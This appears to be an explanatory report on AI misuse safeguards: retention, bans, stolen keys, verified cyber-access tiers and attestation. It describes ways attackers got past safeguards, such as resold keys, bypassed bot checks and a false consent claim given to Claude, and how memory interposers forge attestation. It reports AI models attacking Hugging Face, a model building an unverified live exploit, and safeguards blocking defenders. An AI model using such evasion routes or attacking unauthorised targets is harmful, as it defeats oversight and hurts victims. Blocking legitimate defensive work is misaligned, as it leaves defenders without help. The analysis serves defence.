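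Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that instant checks aren't enough for its most capable models, because sophisticated misuse can involve many sessions and accounts. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company now keeps prompts and replies from Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days by default, and longer during a safety investigation. The rule affected businesses with zero-retention agreements but not people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. Even a reputable business can be the source of an attack if somebody steals its API key, and in one case a thief used a stolen key for about three weeks.

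Anthropic's proposed compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, can keep stored conversations in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic and send any alarms to the customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic employees. This suits a bank that worries about stolen keys or a dishonest employee. It would do much less if the customer were the attacker, because the attacker would be reviewing the alarms. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026 and has meanwhile let eligible organizations use Fable without retention, though the real-time classifiers still apply to them.

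OpenAI faces the same difficulty. Its existing checks for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). In August 2026 the company previewed Private Safety Processing, a system designed to find patterns across related interactions without giving up zero retention. The system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI had not yet published the technical details at that point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, so outsiders could not assess how well the system worked. OpenAI already makes one exception to zero retention, keeping images that its systems flag as apparent child sexual abuse material, which US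 law requires it to report.

Data retention matters most for customers for whom the provider has loosened its classifiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives approved security professionals fewer blocks, normally requires data retention and human review of automated alarms. But until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is available, organizations with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the program without retention. Anthropic then blocks fewer requests in real time and has no stored conversations to review, so it depends heavily on having correctly judged who the customer is.

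## Accounts and identity: bans, stolen keys and verified access

If a classifier blocks one request, the attacker can send another. To do more than delay the attacker, the provider has to connect the request to a person or organization, which it does through the account, and keep that person or organization from coming back. An attacker who writes the scaffold can't edit the provider's account records, but they can use somebody else's account, or so many accounts that losing one hardly matters.

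### From an alarm to a ban

An investigation can start with an automated alarm or an outside tip. Anthropic learned from outside researchers about a Russian operator who used Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Investigators then examine the account's activity and look for connections. In another case, about 70 news websites looked independent but used the same hosting, and Anthropic traced them to a single Claude account.

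If the evidence is good enough, the provider bans the account, and sometimes the whole organization behind it, as Anthropic did in the radio case. Anthropic also built automated detection for that operation's pattern of behaviour, so the operator couldn't resume the same work unnoticed just by opening a new account.

The provider can also warn victims, the authorities and other companies. It may share indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses and web domains that a security team can search for in its records. Anthropic published indicators for several of the groups it described in September 2026, which it hadn't done for GTG-1002. Indicators go out of date when attackers move to new servers, and GTG-20006 used disposable servers. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with industry partners "where appropriate", so it isn't clear how much other AI companies receive or how soon.

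Even a quick ban may come too late for the current victim. Anthropic investigated several criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of their breaches went from first access to bulk theft in hours. In another, they went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. At that speed, a ban mainly protects the next victim, and only if the attacker can't easily get another account. Influence operations take longer to set up, and Anthropic stopped several before they found an audience.

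### Misuse on somebody else's key

In spring 2026, a lone activist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 attacked European political organizations for a month using only stolen API keys. The keys' owners had accidentally exposed them in publicly shared software. The attacker switched between keys, which mixed the malicious requests with the real customers' traffic. The attacker took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign-management service, and also built a dark-web service where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

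Criminals linked to ShinyHunters found AI keys while stealing from other companies, and used one of them for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity service and continued an attack on a nonprofit. A breach can take three hours, so three weeks is a very long time for a stolen key to keep working.

A thief can resell a stolen key or use it for computing at the owner's expense. The key also hides the thief's identity, because the provider records the activity under the owner's account. This weakens monitoring that relies on account history, because the history belongs to an honest business. If that business does security work, the thief's requests may not look unusual.

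Banning the account that a stolen key belongs to would also punish the account's owner. The provider can instead revoke just the key, but this doesn't identify the thief, who may have others. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the operators of the Android malware PROMPTSPY could replace its Gemini key remotely, without reinstalling anything on infected phones.

In the ShinyHunters cases, every stolen AI key came from a customer's systems and none from Anthropic's own. A provider can therefore protect its servers well and still lose control of access, because customers leave keys in public code, phone apps and websites, and criminals attack the software that connects customers to AI providers. In March 2026, a criminal group claimed responsibility for tampering with one widely used program of this kind. Google thinks the tampering could have exposed a considerable number of keys.

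### Pooled, resold and disposable accounts

Some attackers collect accounts in bulk. Google describes a China-linked group that pooled several accounts behind a relay, a server that can spread requests across them. Another China-linked group tried to use software that automatically registers paid accounts, gets past bot checks, and immediately cancels the subscriptions. Google says such methods let attackers exploit free trials and protect their work from bans.

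Spreading an attack across a pool of accounts can leave only part of the record in each one. If the pool's operator also sells access, each account may contain unrelated requests from many buyers, and the provider can't tell which buyer sent a suspicious request. Google recommends that providers look for network patterns typical of the relays that route requests through these pools, which could let providers act against a whole pool at once.

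Anthropic found that criminals sell stolen keys and login sessions to brokers, who supply unofficial resellers. The resellers replace each key when its usage runs out. Their customers may also become victims. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' real Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers.

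Bans still raise an attacker's costs. If a replacement account costs *c* and lasts an average of *T* days before the provider bans it, continuous access costs about *c*/*T* a day. For example, a $20 account that lasts ten days costs $2 a day. Banning accounts ten times faster raises this to $20 a day, and so does making each account ten times more expensive. An espionage agency could easily pay either amount. An attacker who steals keys or uses free trials needs only effort to get the next one, so the provider gains little from faster bans unless it also makes new access harder to obtain.

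### Attackers who use several providers

The group with the relay had accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models, so if one company had banned it, it would still have had access to the other two companies' models. CyberCartel also combined models from several companies, and GTG-50029's agents checked findings from different models.

An attacker can split work between providers, so that one gets ordinary coding questions and another gets a request to sort stolen documents, and neither might have enough evidence for a ban. Providers can compare indicators, such as a network address that both have seen, but this fails if the attacker uses separate servers for each provider. Sharing prompts would reveal more, but customers who don't want one provider to store their prompts would probably object more to several companies exchanging them.

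### GTG-50020's failed attempts to reach an unreleased model

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, found ordinary access much easier to steal than tightly restricted access. It had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial technology companies, and had sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for data stolen from one victim. It then turned to the AI industry, where it tricked one vendor's automated testing system into revealing the vendor's keys to several providers' models. It used those keys to continue attacking that vendor and others. A later campaign from the same servers attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

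The group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and all of them failed. The same people stole ordinary keys, so a lack of skill doesn't fully explain the failure. A more likely reason is that few people can use an unreleased model, while many customers hold keys to a released one and any of them may be careless.

It is still only one group's failure, and Anthropic doesn't explain what stopped each attempt. Anthropic also reports that other groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programs. Each organization a provider admits to such a program therefore gives attackers another possible way in.

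### What verified customers get

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model so that they could prepare their defences (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The project began with about 50 participants and added 150 in June, including power, water and healthcare organizations (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*). Providers now restrict some capabilities of released models in a similar way, through verified access.

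Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program at first covered only Opus and Sonnet models. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers in October, all of which include Mythos models. Glasswing members move to the highest tier. OpenAI's equivalent began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of a product called Daybreak. The table gives the rules in both companies' current guides.

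| Access level | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, checking software flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
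| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organizations and governments | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Specialized cyber models, and fewer refusals on the newest general models |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organizations, with separate approval | OpenAI's newest cyber model |

Anthropic asks individuals for government photo identification and sometimes a live selfie, and organizations for their registration details. For Red Team Access, a penetration-testing firm also needs independent evidence of its work, such as an accreditation or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. This evidence matters because an identity check doesn't show what an applicant intends to do. Criminals such as GTG-50020 can also get past identity checks. GTG-50020 created accounts that passed automated checks on exchanges and marketplaces,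 and took over sessions that real people had just verified.

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier removes the server-side cyber safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, on a set of advanced requests such as developing a chain of exploits, Sol completed 1.5% with the safeguards on and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers through the Red tier, completed 95%. Someone who gained control of a Red account would therefore face few refusals, and OpenAI would depend heavily on account security and monitoring to stop them.

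OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example from an earlier form of the trusted access program. The standard GPT-5.5 wouldn't write a demonstration exploit for a published flaw, but the version for verified users did. When asked to test the exploit on a live website, the verified version offered a safer check, while the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack. The request contained no proof that the customer owned the website. Verifying customers makes such requests more believable, but it doesn't let the model verify each target.

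OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026, at first to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should reduce accidents during honest work, but a dishonest customer could set a scope that includes a victim's systems.

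### What providers still watch and forbid

Verified customers still have to follow the provider's rules. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. It normally requires data retention and human review, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time. OpenAI forbids customers from testing systems without authorization or sharing their access with outsiders. It monitors use, and approval for Daybreak doesn't automatically include zero data retention.

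Both companies have also made stolen keys less useful. Anthropic's Defense Access allows only API keys that expire within seven days. The ShinyHunters affiliates used their stolen key for three weeks, which a seven-day limit would have prevented. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will allow no API keys, and its two higher tiers already require organizations to turn them off. Anthropic recommends a system in which the customer's software proves its identity and receives temporary credentials.

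OpenAI began requiring hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts in September 2026. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also checks whether API requests come from approved network addresses. An intruder who controls a computer inside the customer's network might still get through, because the requests would come from an approved address. Neither measure prevents misuse by the verified customer.

### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

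The main objection to these controls is that they can block defenders in an emergency. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the July 2026 evaluation, Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine and didn't yet know who was responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried to analyze the events with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code.

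The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own infrastructure. It helped them do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data, including the passwords and other credentials in it, inside the company.

The attacking models had none of these difficulties, because OpenAI had reduced their refusals and turned off its production classifiers to measure their full ability. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is harming security. The comparison is a little unfair to verified access, since an ordinary criminal wouldn't have had OpenAI's internal models. But criminals can use the same open-weight models as Hugging Face, and they don't have to follow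 any provider's rules.

Hugging Face recommended that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens, but said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was more critical when he spoke to Forlini for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). He said responders can't work with tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get their accounts flagged, and that open models let them work "without asking anyone's permission". Delangue's business is built around open models, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many other defenders were also experiencing high refusal rates across the leading models.

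OpenAI (2026) said it had responded by giving Hugging Face verified access through its trusted-access program, and it encouraged other defenders to apply. Soni and Singh reported that Anthropic didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked whether safeguards were hindering security work. In October, Anthropic gave a general justification for its default blocks, saying that defenders and attackers use the same skills. The Defense tier now explicitly covers incident response.

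Verified access helps organizations that apply before they need it. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which is slow for a company with an intruder in its network. Verification also doesn't let a customer keep all its data in-house, and a company holding stolen passwords may care about that as much as about model refusals.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, cited the case to argue that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. This is a reasonable argument for allowing more log analysis, which explains an attack that has already happened and probably gives criminals little new ability. The argument is weaker for tasks such as writing difficult exploits, where the best hosted models may be much more capable than open-weight models.

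The incident also increased support for open security tools. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations to develop them, partly out of frustration that Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Such tools would let responders work without a provider's approval, but attackers could use many of them too.

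### Privacy, exclusion and small organizations

Verified access also requires defenders to give up some privacy. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security specialists in Anthropic's program accept closer surveillance in return for models without the usual filters. Their prompts can be unusually sensitive because they may describe flaws that an organization hasn't yet fixed. If the provider stores these prompts, an attacker who gained access to them would have a list of weaknesses to exploit.

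Some honest defenders won't qualify. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier at either company. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. These precautions make it harder for a hostile government to obtain the models through a local company, but they could exclude a legitimate company because of where it operates.

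Nationality restrictions can also disrupt companies that have access. In June 2026, the US government's order against Anthropic's models targeted access by foreign nationals. An industry commentator quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that a "blunt restriction" could slow repairs and divide security teams, which often include people from several countries. A verification program with strict nationality rules would cause the same problem, although the order wasn't part of one.

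Small and new firms may struggle with the paperwork. A small testing firm without any of the accepted credentials can still apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Reviews normally take about two weeks, but high demand has slowed them. A large company can usually assign someone to handle the application, while a small firm may have to take a tester off paid work.

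Many small organizations don't have their own security team and would hire a specialist anyway. Anthropic can approve a managed service, in which the specialist's staff use Claude and the client receives only the finished work. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar arrangement, in which only the approved partner has access to the models. The client then doesn't need an account that somebody could steal, but it has to find an approved specialist it can afford.

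Anthropic also offers help that doesn't require a project to hire anyone, and in October it launched free security scans for open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026). It acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but had not yet reduced the overall risk enough. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* had earlier announced $35 million in Claude credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. Maintainers are often short of time, so reports of flaws help them much more if someone also helps with the repairs.

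## Attestation: proving what software is running

A provider that has verified a customer's identity still doesn't know what software the customer runs. An approved security tester might use the provider's own client, a modified copy of it or a home-made scaffold, and the requests from all three can look alike. Remote attestation could help the provider tell them apart. A chip in the customer's machine records which software has loaded and signs a report, and the provider checks the signature.

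Attestation works well for people who want to prove what software their own computers are running. It is much harder to secure against an attacker who owns the computer, because the chip has to keep its signing key secret from someone with physical access to it. In 2025, researchers defeated that protection on current server chips with equipment costing less than $1,000.

### How a machine proves what it is running

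*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general process for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. A provider might use this process to accept requests only from machines running its approved client. It starts in the chip factory, where the maker gives each chip a private signing key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate lets the provider confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. In many uses, the device's owner must not be able to extract the private key, because anyone who has it can forge reports about what software the device is running.

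When the machine starts, it measures its software. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code. Code fixed permanently in the hardware measures the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system), the bootloader measures the core of the operating system, and the operating system can then measure the client. A common way to combine the fingerprints is

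*m<sub>k</sub>* = hash(*m*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, hash(*s<sub>k</sub>*))

where *s<sub>k</sub>* is the *k*-th piece of software to load. The final value depends on every piece and on their order. Each layer measures the next one before starting it, so by the time a modified program runs, its fingerprint is already in the record.

When the client connects, the provider's server sends a nonce, a random number it hasn't used before. The chip signs the final measurement together with the nonce and returns the signed report. Without the nonce, an attacker could copy a report from a machine running the approved software and send it again later.

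The provider, or a checking service it trusts, then confirms that a known manufacturer certified the key, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurement matches an approved version of the software. It can also refuse machines that lack recent security fixes. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes how the company adds repaired components to the trusted set after a flaw, so that attestation can cover them.

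If nobody has extracted the key, a valid report is good evidence that this code loaded on a genuine chip, but weaker evidence of what the machine is doing now. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements may date from start-up, and exploiting a flaw in the client after it has loaded may not change them.

The attestation report also doesn't cover the operator's purpose, whether the files and messages the client reads are true, or what the operator does with the output. A member of GTG-1002 could have run a genuine client on a genuine chip and still told Claude that the target had agreed to a security test.

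### Requiring the provider's own client

With attestation, Anthropic could in principle accept requests only from unmodified copies of Claude Code. This would stop an attacker from deleting the client's permission prompts or rewriting its conversation history. But the attacker would be the one answering the prompts, and could control the unmodified client from another program, as GTG-1002 did. Requiring Claude Code would also have excluded few of the attackers in Anthropic's study of banned accounts, because so many of them already used it.

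The provider would get a more reliable record of each run, because a genuine client reports the command results it actually received, and this would help monitoring a little. But the commands run on a machine the attacker has set up, so the attacker can provide a forged contract or a fake company network as easily as before.

Requiring attestation would mainly burden honest developers who write their own scaffolds, and people whose computers lack a suitable chip would lose access too.

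The client checks that providers use today are much simpler, and their purpose is mainly commercial. In January 2026, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had confirmed new measures against outside programs that posed as Claude Code. Programs such as OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had let people use flat-rate Claude subscriptions outside Anthropic's client. To do this, they sent headers, short labels attached to each request, that identified them as Claude Code.

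Anthropic's stated reason was mostly that the outside programs caused bugs and usage patterns it couldn't diagnose. Many users suspected that the real reason was cost. The most expensive individual subscription was $200 a month, and one user estimated that a month of heavy use could cost more than $1,000 at API prices. Both explanations are plausible. The new checks also automatically banned some accounts by mistake, and Anthropic said it was reversing those bans.

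Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* now reserves subscription logins for Claude Code and the company's other applications. Developers of other products must use API keys or a supported cloud service, and a business that includes Claude Code in its own product may not modify it. TechDefused reports that Anthropic subscriptions also no longer cover outside agents such as OpenClaw, whose users now pay by usage. In February, Google had already restricted some subscribers who used OpenClaw, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a timeline on a personal blog.

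None of this stops an attacker from writing a scaffold, because the API is the permitted way to do that. The attacker only has to pay API prices or steal a key. The headers are also as easy to fake as the browser labels that MSN once relied on. A provider can look for subtler differences in behaviour, but it will sometimes guess wrong, as the mistaken bans showed. Attestation would reduce the guessing for customers who have the hardware.

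### Agents that sign their requests to websites

Website operators also want to know what is connecting to their sites. A shop may welcome an agent that buys things for a customer but not a program that copies its whole catalogue, and the two can look much the same. Web Bot Auth, a proposal that the internet company Cloudflare helped develop, lets operators sign their agents' requests. The operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a web address it controls. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the site's name and an expiry time, and the site checks it against the published key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way, and the payment company Visa has built a similar scheme for shopping agents.

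The signature identifies who operates the agent but not what software it runs, so this isn't attestation in the strict sense. It still helps honest operators, because a site can admit a known company's agent, limit how fast it works, and complain to the company if it misbehaves. An impostor can't impersonate the company without its private key.

But an attacker can leave out the signature and make the agent look like an ordinary browser. If the site refused all unsigned visitors, it would turn away almost all of its human customers. The attacker could also register a new web address and sign with a new key, which would prove only that the same unknown party has returned. Someone who breaks in through a flaw in the server's software doesn't need the site to recognize them.

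Sites can demand more at particular points, such as login or payment. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of FIDO, the standard behind many security keys, which uses attestation to show a website that a trustworthy device checked the user's fingerprint or PIN. This makes it hard for a remote thief to log in to someone else's account, but it does little to stop an attacker who logs in to their own account and then hands the session to an agent.

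### Agents on an organisation's own machines

An organisation that runs its own computers can demand much more, because it installs the checks itself. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) designed AEGIS for research supercomputers, where many people's agents share storage and processors. They were concerned that agents could be hijacked. For example, a scientist might ask an agent to process genetic data, and one of the files might contain hidden instructions to send the data elsewhere. Ordinary access controls would let the agent comply, because it has the scientist's permissions.

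AEGIS attests to what an agent does, whereas conventional attestation covers only the code that has loaded. Before the agent starts, the system draws up a task profile that lists the folders the agent may read, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may use and the amount of data it may send out. A monitor on each machine watches the agent's file and network operations and sends signed evidence to a central verifier. If the agent violates its profile, the verifier can have the scheduler slow, suspend or end the job. The verifier also compares agents with each other, so it can raise an alert when one writes to a shared folder and another soon reads from it.

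AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that Li and colleagues implemented, typically in under a second. They argue that a profile of permitted actions is harder to evade than a list of known attacks, because disguising a forbidden action doesn't make it permitted. That is true of actions the profile forbids, but in one test the profiles alone detected only 75% of attacks. AEGIS detected the rest only with a second layer that looks for known attack patterns, which is the kind of matching the researchers consider easier to evade.

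AEGIS assumes that the attacker starts without administrator rights and that the defender controls the scheduler, the monitors and the verifier's signing keys. An attacker who owns the cluster would control all of these, and could write a profile that permits everything or choose not to install AEGIS. Like Fokou's Parallax, AEGIS protects an owner from a hijacked agent but doesn't protect anyone else from the owner.

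### Encrypted weights on a customer's server

A developer could use attestation to send a model to customers without letting them copy it. The developer sends the customer the encrypted weights. The customer starts an approved program inside a trusted execution environment, and the chip signs a report of what is running there. If the report passes, the developer's server releases the decryption key to that environment only, and the program decrypts the weights in protected memory. Birkholz and colleagues describe this arrangement for device makers who want to hide a model even from the customer, and Intel's tutorials for its attestation service include a demonstration.

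The customer could use the model but couldn't retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer could also build input and output classifiers into the approved program. Changing them would change the measurement, and the server would then withhold the key. Some safeguards that normally run on a provider's servers would therefore work on hardware the provider doesn't own.

Safeguards would lose some of their strength if they moved to the customer's machine. If the machine works offline, nobody outside it can compare sessions, and an attacker can try thousands of wordings without risking a ban. The approved program could send reports to the developer, but many customers would want this arrangement because it keeps their prompts in-house. It could benefit both a hospital that wants privacy and a developer that wants to protect its model, but it protects the developer only to the extent that the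 chip resists tampering by a dishonest customer.

Ordinary PCs are poorly suited to this kind of attestation because Intel has withdrawn SGX from its consumer chips. Darkbloom, an Eigen Labs project, runs AI models on strangers' Apple computers and tries to keep the owners from interfering. It relies on the operating system's defences and doesn't encrypt memory in hardware, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at Ritual, a company that itself uses trusted execution environments. The engineer considers this protection about as strong as a well-secured software container, which is much weaker than what server chips are meant to provide.

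### Physical attacks on trusted execution environments

Since September 2025, researchers have also published a series of attacks on the security features of server chips. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical server) from the company running the server, while Intel's SGX protects smaller programs. All three encrypt what the processor stores in memory. Each attack targets this encryption using an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

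| Attack | Published | Protections defeated | Reported cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | About $50 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel TDX, Intel Scalable SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $200 |

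Researchers used the Battering RAM attack to read memory that SGX should have protected and to break SEV-SNP's attestation on fully updated machines. According to SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*, an attacker would need only brief access to the server, and no software or firmware update can fix the weakness. KU Leuven, where several of the researchers are based, attributes the weakness to the hardware design and warns that an attack can leave no trace.

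WireTap and TEE.fail damaged attestation more directly because they extracted the signing keys. The Ritual engineer recounts that in one TEE.fail test, the researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's checking software gave it the highest level of trust. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* adds that stolen keys also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, so someone could run an AI model without protection while making it appear protected. Large models mostly run on such processors, so forged reports threaten encrypted weights. A developer's server would accept the forged report and release the decryption key.

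Intel responded to these attacks in *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists several recent generations of its Xeon server processors and repeats the company's position that it doesn't promise protection against physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces that AMD plans no mitigation, for the same reason. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes fixes released in December 2025 for a different flaw that also required physical access. AMD probably fixed that flaw because a firmware update could address it.

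The companies' position is fairly reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, because a large cloud company guards its data centres with biometric locks, cameras and armed staff, and an outsider would struggle to reach a server. But a hostile owner of a server can open the case at any time. According to a summary relayed in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which the owner has too.

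Breaking one chip can be enough to leak encrypted weights, because a single decrypted copy can spread and revoking the chip's key afterwards won't recall it. It therefore hardly helps that, unlike the HDCP master key leak, the break doesn't expose the keys of every other chip. Spending $1,000 and some weeks of a specialist's time would be little compared with the many millions of dollars the weights cost to produce.

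### What has changed since 2025

Active attacks change what the processor reads from memory. The newest, DDRop, was the first of them to work on DDR5, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Its discoverers could read a protected virtual machine's memory and make their own machine pass attestation as a trusted one. Server chips are vulnerable because full protection would have to cover a very large memory, so their designers left out the check that would tell the processor whether it is reading the latest version of its data.

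Researchers have also found attacks that work without physical tampering. Tom's Hardware describes one on AMD servers, called Fabricked, that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports by changing the firmware that starts the machine. AMD's design treats that firmware as untrusted, so the company couldn't call the attack out of scope. Flaws like this are usually easier to fix than physical ones, and attestation can then identify machines that haven't installed the fix.

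Attestation can also fail in how it is tied to a network connection. In research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, a client could check a genuine, unmodified server and still send its encrypted data to a different machine. The protocol established what software the server ran but not which machine the client was connected to. Sardar's team tested seven ways of binding the two together, and none prevented the diversion, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems included one that Meta uses for WhatsApp. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the finding but argues that it concerns one type of protocol and not attestation itself. Anjuna sells a competing design, but the distinction is fair.

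It has been more useful to ask who physically holds the machine. The Ritual engineer points out that Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, so anyone with a suitable server can run it in a basement and produce a report that looks like one from Google's data centre. This seemed harmless before the 2025 attacks, because the chip was supposed to protect its contents wherever it was.

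*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft by Intel authors, proposes a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. A verifier would check that the identifier in the statement matches the one in the attestation report. A model developer could then release its decryption key only to machines that a trusted cloud company had claimed as its own. The statement can go out of date if the machine changes owner. Intel's software makes it valid for five years by default, though the draft recommends shorter periods.

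Several blockchain networks had let anyone with a valid attestation report join, and WireTap demonstrated attacks on four of them. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response now uses some other means to restrict who can join, or already did. This is sensible, but it gives up the original attraction of attestation, which was that you could trust a machine without trusting its owner.

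### Chips that enforce rules

Some researchers want AI chips to enforce limits as well as report what software they are running. In 2024, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed adding a security module to advanced chips. In one version, the chip would need a signed, time-limited licence to run. When the licence expired, the chip would stop or slow down until it received another, and the issuer could refuse to renew the licence of a smuggled chip. A later proposal, known as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would also disable the processor if someone tried to open its casing.

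A chip could also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends a challenge, and the chip signs a reply at once. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after *t* seconds, the chip can be at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay a reply, so a slow one doesn't prove that the chip is far away. The method fails if somebody has extracted the chip's signing key, because another machine closer to the server could then answer for the chip. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, proposed location checks for exported AI chips.

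Rules about time, place and the number of connected chips are much easier to enforce than rules about purpose, because a chip does much the same arithmetic whether an agent is attacking a hospital or repairing the hospital's software. A chip could be designed to run only weights signed by an approved developer. This would block models whose refusals somebody had removed, but also every model that a university or small company had adapted for legitimate work.

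The most practical objection is that very many unrestricted chips already exist. A rule that applied only to new chips would take years to have much effect. If owners retired 20% of the old chips each year, about a third would still be running after five years (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33), and attackers would have a reason to keep theirs. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so an attacker may need only a few chips. These proposals seem better suited to controlling large training projects, which need thousands of new chips, than to stopping someone from running a model that is already public.

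The casing would also have to work better than the protections in current servers. Manufacturers can design for physical attacks when customers pay for it. In November 2026 AMD announced chips in its Versal line that resist "sophisticated physical attacks", according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. But that series is made for embedded equipment, not for the large servers that run the strongest models. The Ritual engineer describes research into signing hardware that doesn't store its key and instead regenerates it from tiny physical variations in the chip, which probing tends to destroy. That research programme alone will take about four years.

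Attestation also raises privacy concerns. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attestation reports reveal a great deal about a device and possibly its users, and can show an attacker which machines run weak firmware. Anonymous attestation can reduce this exposure by proving only that a machine belongs to a large group of genuine ones. But a licensing authority would have to identify a smuggled chip to cut it off, so strong anonymity makes enforcement against individual chips harder.

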